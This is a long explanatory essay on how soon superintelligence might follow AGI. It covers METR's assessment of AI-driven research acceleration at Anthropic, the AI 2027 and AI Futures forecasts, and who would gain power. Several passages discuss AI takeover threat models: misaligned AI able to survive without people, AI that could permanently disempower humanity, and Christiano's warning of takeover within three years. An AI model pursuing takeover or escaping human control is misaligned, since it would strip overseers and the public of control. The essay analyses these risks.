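The company could choose shorter runs. A one-month run uses a third of the computing power of a three-month run on the same chips, which puts the resulting model about half an order of magnitude behind. That loss is small compared with the whole gap of five orders of magnitude. With twelve generations a year, each would need only 2.6 times the effective compute of the last to close the gap within the year. A one-day run would lose about two orders of magnitude compared with a three-month run.

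Training time therefore makes an interval of a few days very unlikely, but a year is still possible. The time companies spend testing a model before they rely on it could matter just as much, though a company in a hurry can skip some tests.

### Data for tasks that are hard to check

AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, because a computer can mark the answers. It can't do this as easily for managing people or planning a business. Suppose it takes six months to find out whether a business strategy worked. If an AI needed ten rounds of trying something and learning from the result, it would need five years, even if a million copies collected plenty of data by trying different strategies at once.

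The main reply is that skills transfer, as Amodei argued to Patel. People also learn to run a company without first running ten others, so it must be possible to learn such skills from much less experience than today's AI needs. Automated researchers could work on finding out how, since this is a problem for software research.

If they fail, the shortage of data will probably delay superintelligence more than it slows AI research, because an AI wouldn't count as superintelligent until it was far better than people at management too.

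### Tasks that only people can do

When AI does most of a job very quickly, the rest of the job takes up nearly all the time. If every task has to get done in fixed proportions, the limit is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share automated ÷ speed of AI)

With infinitely fast AI, automating 90% of the work makes the whole job ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Tadepalli's equation gives a speedup of about 370 times at 90%, because it allows extra work on the automated tasks to make up for some of the work people don't have time to do.

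The share of work left to people also shrinks as AI improves, so this limit may slow progress for only a short time. The exception is work that people choose to keep, such as approving an expensive training run, which a company can leave to people for as long as it accepts slower progress.

There is some evidence on how much coding tools alone have helped. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. For example, if code counts for a third of research and everything else for two thirds, an eightfold increase in code alone multiplies total output by the cube root of eight, which is two.

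Kwa assumes that today's code is as good as older code and no more verbose, which is questionable when AI writes most of it. He also notes that others at METR disagree with him.

### Slow physical experiments

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that no amount of intelligence can make a physical test finish sooner. A drug trial or a materials test takes as long as it takes, and a cleverer scientist only chooses better tests. In Luuk's model, the chance of choosing a hypothesis that works is:

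chance of success = J + (1 − J) × q

Here J is how often the scientist picks the best hypothesis available, and q is the share of hypotheses that would work, which is also the chance that a guess succeeds. Luuk gives an ordinary scientist a J of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a J of 0.9. The superintelligent scientist progresses nine times as fast when almost no hypotheses work, but only 1.7 times as fast when half of them work, because guessing then does nearly as well.

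Luuk's simulations gave similar results, with advantages of 1.8 to 8.9 times. When each test took a hundred times as long, even a scientist with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. In a digital setting, making the scientists wait for authorisation at some steps cut the superintelligent scientist's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8.

The logic is sound, but the ninefold ceiling follows from the values Luuk chose for J. His scientists also test hypotheses one at a time, whereas a real AI workforce could run thousands of tests in parallel and might invent quicker ones.

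Luuk accepts that trial and error is much faster in purely digital work. Because most AI software research is digital, slow physical experiments would do little to delay the step from AGI to superintelligence. They would matter far more to what superintelligence could do afterwards.

### Years of progress per calendar year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, calls "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery terms and thinks it is more useful to forecast AI's effect on physical technology. She takes the average rate of progress over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at that rate these fields would make in each calendar year if, from 2028, AI could do all of their intellectual work.

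People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve its own software until it is vastly superhuman, which might take months, while physical technology changes little. They expect AI to then develop technologies within months or even days that would have taken people centuries.

People who expect a slow takeoff also believe in the feedback, but they think it needs robots and factories as well as software. They still expect a world like science fiction within years, with visible changes in physical technology before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking.

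Many sceptics about AI risk would give a number close to one. They think AI might speed up research modestly, or only keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed down.

This is Cotra's explanation of why people who all expect AGI within a few years can disagree completely about how dangerous it is. The effect of a lead shows why the number matters so much:

lead in technology = lead in time × years of progress per calendar year

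A country that is six months ahead in AI is six months ahead in weapons if the number is 1, five years ahead if it is 10, and two centuries ahead if it is 400. The number also affects the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Such an AI would be much more dangerous if it could quickly invent what it needed to survive without people.

Some of the disagreement is still about definitions. Cotra suspects that people with the very shortest timelines often mean something milder by "AGI", which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

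The yardstick is good because it is about changes that everybody could see. But it averages over very different fields, and a chip designer can do far more on a computer than someone testing how batteries age. Nobody can measure with it yet, because no AI does all the intellectual work in any of these fields. Luuk's ninefold ceiling would mean about nine years of progress per calendar year, which is closer to the slow view than the fast one.

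### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their findings on 5 November. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they had access to:

- test scores for unreleased models
- records of computing power and of how efficient training had become
- staff numbers, staff surveys and the amount of code written
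- about fifteen interviews with key employees

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the report, METR says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

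The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

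The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that reasonable alternative analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

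The choice of index matters too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and long multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. He would pay more attention to Anthropic's, because programming is more useful for AI research. But a company is most likely to have optimised for its own index.

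The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi thinks that, with the released models alone, someone could still argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

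METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and there was no comparable Anthropic working without AI to check it against.

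Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls. Those using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

The gap between twelve and 1.7 still bears on how scarce computing power is. In the equation for experiments, twelve times the labour gives 1.8 times the pace if σ is 0.5, and 3.5 times if σ is 1. If the employees are right, Anthropic may already be short of chips for experiments. If they are only three times as productive, the equation gives 1.5 times the pace at σ = 0.5 and 1.7 times at σ = 1, so there is little sign of a shortage.

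METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments over the next twelve months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. A limit that doesn't matter at twice the old pace could matter a great deal at twenty times that pace.

So far AI has mostly helped Anthropic's researchers rather than replaced them. According to Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

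Infobae also reports that METR gives two reasons its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Thezvi, however, suspects that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. METR says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it.

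### Anthropic's threshold

A doubling in the pace of AI research matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of that research, and the company has been comparing its progress with a factor of two. If research moves twice as fast, a safety project that takes a year has to be ready for models that would previously have taken two years to arrive.

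In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

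METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further, saying that from her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

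In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risks. It criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

The confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide for anyone to tell 1.97 from 2. A threshold of exactly 2 therefore leaves the company a lot of room to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. It would be safer to act once the threshold falls well inside the range of plausible values, as it already did in August.

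McCandlish replied on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's study harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

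### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A company could do research at twice its old pace for many years without an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress at the old pace as a tenfold increase in effective compute. If the pace stayed at double that rate, crossing Aschenbrenner's gap of five tenfold increases would take 30 months. If the pace doubled again after the first year, the crossing would take 21 months. To cross the gap in under a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, a company would need to average more than five times the old pace. These figures assume that test scores and effective compute rise together, which may not be true.

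According to METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, separately models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. METR's study of Anthropic mostly answers the easier question of whether research has sped up.

Improvements in AI can help produce further improvements, but too weakly for the process to sustain itself. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each improvement helps researchers find further improvements worth a fifth as much. The original improvement then leads to a fifth more, then a twenty-fifth, and so on, for a total of 1.25 times the original. The process fades out unless people keep adding improvements of their own. To sustain itself, it would need feedback at least five times as strong, so that each round was at least as big as the one before.

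METR's twofold estimate doesn't show whether the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. That depends on how much the next improvement adds to the pace of progress. AI became useful to Anthropic's researchers after years of work by people and enormous spending on chips, so its benefit today could be large even if each new improvement adds little.

The index's focus on easily checked tasks matters here too. AI may be getting much better at well-specified work while barely improving at the messier work around it. If so, the tasks that people still have to do should limit the speed-up.

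### Which disagreements more data could settle

Some of these disputes are about the recent past, and somebody already has the facts. They include whether Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9, and how much more its employees get done. Publishing more of METR's evidence would help to answer these questions, as would similar studies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since METR's covers only one company. How well AI does at messier research is also mostly a question about data, and testing the newest unreleased models on long projects could answer much of it.

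Disagreements about bottlenecks are mainly about how to extrapolate. Two forecasters could agree on every number for 2026 and still disagree about 2028, because nobody has seen what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold but the number of chips doesn't. Questions about Cotra's yardstick are even harder to settle in advance, because it concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

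The next year should help show whether Anthropic's pace of progress is still increasing. If it stays at twice the old pace, Anthropic's models will gain about two more years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, by October 2027, or about four if the pace doubles again. METR's method is accurate enough to distinguish these two cases, as long as Anthropic keeps giving outsiders the scores of its unreleased models.

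## Forecasts of the interval and what they imply for dates

To put a date on superintelligence, a forecaster needs a date for AGI and an estimate of the interval after it. People who agree on one often disagree on the other. Somebody could expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2060, or AGI in 2050 and superintelligence six months later.

### Surveys

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people, most of them AI researchers. They defined human-level AI as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked how likely it was that AI which "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%.

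AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022. Its starting point was harder to reach, since machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated how likely it was that AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. AI could qualify by being either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median probability for two years was 10% in both surveys, and the median for thirty years rose from 50% to 60%. Respondents thought technological progress was more likely to become about ten times faster, giving that a 20% chance within two years and 80% within thirty.

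The forecasting website Metaculus has had a question since 2020 on how many months after the first AGI the first superintelligence will arrive. Another of its questions measures the interval from "weak" AGI, which only has to pass a short list of tests. A consistent forecaster should predict a longer interval for that question.

Müller and Bostrom's medians imply a typical interval of between ten and twenty years, depending on how the probability rises between year two and year thirty. Most people who have built detailed models of takeoff expect a few years at most. They have thought about the question for much longer than survey respondents have, but people who already suspect a fast takeoff are more likely to spend months modelling it.

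A pilot survey by METR (2025) helps explain the disagreement. METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) to suppose that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The surveyed experts thought it more likely than not that growth in effective compute would then become three times as fast, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. So even if everybody agreed that AI could replace human researchers, they would still disagree about how much faster that growth would become.

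### Adding the two forecasts together

It is tempting to add the median interval to the median date of AGI, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028, 2034 or 2050, and that the interval is equally likely to be six months, three years or thirty years. The two medians add up to 2037. If the interval doesn't depend on the date of AGI, there are nine equally likely dates for superintelligence:

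| | Interval of 6 months | 3 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2028 | mid-2028 | 2031 | 2058 |
| AGI in 2034 | mid-2034 | 2037 | 2064 |
| AGI in 2050 | mid-2050 | 2053 | 2080 |

The middle of the nine dates is mid-2050, more than thirteen years later than the date given by adding the medians. It is later because both forecasts have a long tail of late outcomes, and either tail is enough to make superintelligence late. Real AI forecasts usually have a long late tail too.

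### Davidson's model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that it would be less than a year and about an 80% chance that it would be less than ten. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a year if nobody deliberately slowed down.

The time from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI, which can do 100%, depends heavily on how much effective compute AGI needs. The best AI of 2023 couldn't readily do 20%. If AGI needs a thousand times as much effective compute as that system, and effective compute grows tenfold every two years, developers would reach AGI in 2029, at most six years after reaching 20%. If AGI needs a billion times as much, they would reach it in 2041, up to eighteen years after reaching 20%. The billionfold increase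 might take even longer, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on training once it is a noticeable share of the world economy.

In Davidson's model, an early AGI and a short interval tend to go together. His original settings gave AGI in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updating those inputs moves the forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

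### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In a November 2025 note to the scenario, they explained that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, though people often treat the year in the title as their central forecast. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

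The accompanying takeoff forecast took the first step as given. It assumed that a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer but much faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project, estimated how long human researchers would need to get there without help from AI and without more chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed that work up:

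calendar time ≈ time for humans alone ÷ average speed-up from AI

| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Years to next milestone, humans alone (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human researchers | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
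| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

Getting from the superhuman coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher would take people about four years. AI would speed up this work by a factor that rises from 5 to 25, with a middle value of about 11, so it would take about four months. The forecasters also gave a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher, in which case this stage would take no time.

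In AI 2027, AI does a total of about 118 years of human research in thirteen months. Nearly all of the speed comes from the multipliers in the last column. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the same work would take almost 24 years. The forecasters based the multipliers on surveys of AI researchers and their own reasoning, and have since added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their 80% interval for superintelligence, from three months to more than seventy years after the superhuman coder, summarises what they knew better than the median of about a year.

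### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a model that simulates AI research in three stages.

The model's first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, starts from METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The model extends the trend in time horizons until the tasks are long enough to imply fully automated coding. It also allows for slower growth in computing power, for AI speeding up research before coding is fully automated, and for time horizons growing faster than exponentially as AI gets close to outperforming people on tasks of any length.

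The length of the next stage, from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, depends on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it can do all the coding, if its taste improves quickly, or if automated coding greatly speeds up research despite the shortage of chips for experiments.

In the final stage, AI does all the research. The forecasters ask whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the one before. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median simulation of the new model, each would take 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take just under ten months at 0.7 and about six and a half years at 1.2. The doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they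 sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Progress is faster in the full model than these figures suggest, because companies also buy more chips and coding continues to improve.

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese trade article, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, a gap of about three years. But the simulations varied greatly. In some, superintelligence followed the Superhuman AI Researcher within months, and in others the acceleration stalled until companies had bought far more computing power.

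With Lifland's settings, his model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. In January 2026, his median date for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between his medians was about three years shorter. He thought the model was too optimistic about when the Automated Coder would arrive and too pessimistic about the speed of progress after it.

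Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the Automated Coder. He also wrongly expected little new evidence about takeoff speeds to appear within a year.

### Revisions up to November 2026

The AI Futures Project stressed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it couldn't confidently predict a particular year. Its median forecasts have since moved a long way, mostly towards earlier dates.

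| Date of forecast | First step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027, by assumption | About a year to superintelligence |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Lifland: 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, 60% within three |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Kokotajlo's takeoff slightly faster |
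| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Very fast takeoffs less likely |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (all forecasters) | 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates in the spring mainly because the time horizons of new models were growing faster than it had expected. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take people three years, and he cut this to one year.

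By August the team had a method that didn't depend on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how much faster AI makes software engineers, and assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the speed-up from an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the excess at five months:

time to Automated Coder = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

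Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time much, but an increase in employees' enthusiasm from one survey to the next would.

The August update moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder slightly earlier but made the very fastest takeoffs less likely. The takeoff forecast changed because the team revised the model to account for the fact that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software.

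METR's study of Anthropic then changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, as reported by thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The team used several methods to estimate the new date:

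| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how productive employees say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
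| Keep only simulations of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's own staff. The February date is the weakest because it comes from simulations selected for matching an outcome that was very unlikely under the model, and such simulations tend to have aggressive settings throughout. When the team also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted progress was slower. The forecasters published quickly, warned that there might be errors, and haven't worked out why their model was so wrong. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

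The update's headline forecasts also imply a very short interval between the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 80%, spread evenly over the year, and that TED-AI always follows L years later. Then:

chance of TED-AI before 2028 = 80% × (1 − L)

A 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028 would then imply an interval of about seven months, and a 65% chance would imply just over two months. The 80% is illustrative, since Lifland and colleagues say only that the Superhuman AI Researcher is "likely" in 2027, but any similar number also gives an interval of months. Reaching superintelligence would take longer.

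The update also uses a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. So his date for AGI has moved by around a decade since 2023, but his estimate of the interval after it has barely changed.

### Other forecasters

Christiano gave similar warnings that month. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at "something like maybe a 1/3" if developers don't slow down. AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so superintelligence within a year would mean an interval of less than a year. Christiano also thinks AI could make ten years of progress in one.

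Christiano has changed his mind about the date more than about the mechanism. The show notes to Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, call his timelines "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. They don't define the event, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable with his new ones. In his lectures this November, he also warned of a high risk that AI takes over within three years. He said there was no model or set of similar past cases from which to calculate that risk, so any number for it is a subjective opinion.

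Patel said that earlier this year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He describes it as AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The AI Futures Project would call that TED-AI, so by its definitions he is forecasting a milestone that comes before superintelligence.

Others accept much of the new evidence but think some people have overreacted. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should be ready for superintelligence in 2027 but not treat it as the baseline.

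Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, gives a wider range in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his view and doubts that anybody knows it. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance within ten. If he is right about this delay and the AI Futures Project is right about takeoff, superintelligence could exist for years before AI did most office work. Alexander points out that an AI that was superintelligent at spreading AI through the economy might shorten the delay.

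The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expects AGI much later. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey set a high bar for AGI, which has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered several months before METR published its study. A late date for AGI doesn't imply a long interval afterwards, and a panelist who expects AGI in 2050 could still agree with Davidson that superintelligence would follow within a year.

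The technologist Ramez Naam questions the evidence behind the early dates. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real research than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

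This is a strong objection to using time horizons to date the Automated Coder. It is weaker against the November forecasts because they depend mostly on Anthropic, and Naam used little or no data from that company, which hasn't released enough detail. Messy work might keep holding research back after AGI, which would lengthen the interval, or handling it might be the last skill to reach human level, which would shorten the measured interval.

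### How the date of AGI affects the interval

Forecasters disagree about whether the interval would be shorter or longer if AGI arrived later. Kokotajlo has argued that a later arrival could make takeoff extremely fast, both because a compute overhang would have built up by then and because the first methods that work will probably waste a lot of computing power, leaving the AI plenty of easy improvements to make.

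The AI Futures Model mostly has the opposite pattern. If AI is good at speeding up research, the first step comes sooner and the interval after it is shorter. If experiments need a lot of scarce computing power, both take longer. In the December 2025 version, doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. METR's study affected the forecasters' own views in a similar way, because evidence that AI was speeding up research led them to expect AGI sooner and to consider a short interval more likely.

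The link between the date of AGI and the length of the interval affects the range of dates for superintelligence. The forecaster described earlier thinks AGI will arrive in 2028, 2034 or 2050 and that the interval will be six months, three years or thirty years. If early AGI always comes with a short interval and late AGI with a long one, superintelligence arrives in mid-2028, 2037 or 2080. If the pairing is reversed, it arrives in 2058, 2037 or mid-2050. The separate forecasts are the same in both cases, but the dates for superintelligence span about 52 years in the first case and 21 in the second.

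The reason for a delay probably matters more than its length. Take an invented case in which AGI would arrive in January 2029 and superintelligence two years later, and something delays AGI by three years. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year until AGI arrives, and the pace of automated research is proportional to the square root of the number of chips. Ignoring any chips bought during the interval itself:

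new interval = 24 months × slowdown from bottlenecks ÷ √(growth in chips)

| Reason for the delay | Growth in chips | Slowdown | Interval | Superintelligence | Moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | – | – | 24 months | January 2031 | – |
| AGI needs a new idea, and companies keep buying chips | 8 times | None | 8.5 months | September 2032 | 20 months |
| AI learns messy work slowly, which also halves the pace of later research | 8 times | 2 times | 17 months | June 2033 | 29 months |
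| Companies can't get more chips, and shortages halve the pace of later research | None | 2 times | 48 months | January 2036 | 60 months |

If a missing idea delays AGI by three years, it delays superintelligence by less than two. Under these assumptions, superintelligence is delayed less than AGI unless bottlenecks slow later research by a factor of at least 2.8 (the square root of eight). If a halt in the supply of new chips causes the delay instead, any slowdown in later research delays superintelligence by more than three years.

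## Whether the first or the second step decides the balance of power

People who agree on when AGI and superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about which one will decide who holds power. Much depends on whether the leader's head start is longer than the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence and then to usable weapons.

### Three views

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to take control of the whole world. He thinks that whether the first project to build superintelligence gains one depends mostly on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. Rival projects are usually a few months to a few years apart, so if takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first will probably finish it before the second starts. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at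 the same time.

Aschenbrenner is more confident that the second step decides the balance of power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence would let a country do decades of military research very quickly. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when he thinks the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. His argument depends on superintelligence producing much better weapons than AGI could, and on the leader having them before anybody catches up or attacks.

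Others would say that the first step decides, because whoever builds AGI controls the research that leads to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give this view some support in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think that fully automated AI research might put a country ahead of its rivals for years, or indefinitely, even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson makes a stronger claim in his Open Philanthropy report, that by the time AI can replace all human cognitive work, there will very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. He is writing about AI overpowering people, but such an AI could presumably also help one country overpower another that had nothing similar.

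These two views are closer than they look. Aschenbrenner thinks power changes hands at superintelligence, but he also thinks the race to AGI will largely determine who gets there. A government that wants to influence the outcome should therefore care more about the arrival of AGI than about the arrival of superintelligence.

AGI might be enough to decide the balance of power inside a country, even without superintelligence. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could have AI watch every citizen for signs of dissent and replace the police and army with robots that never rebel. But this requires a huge number of competent, obedient workers more than genius, and AGI could supply them once somebody had built the robots.

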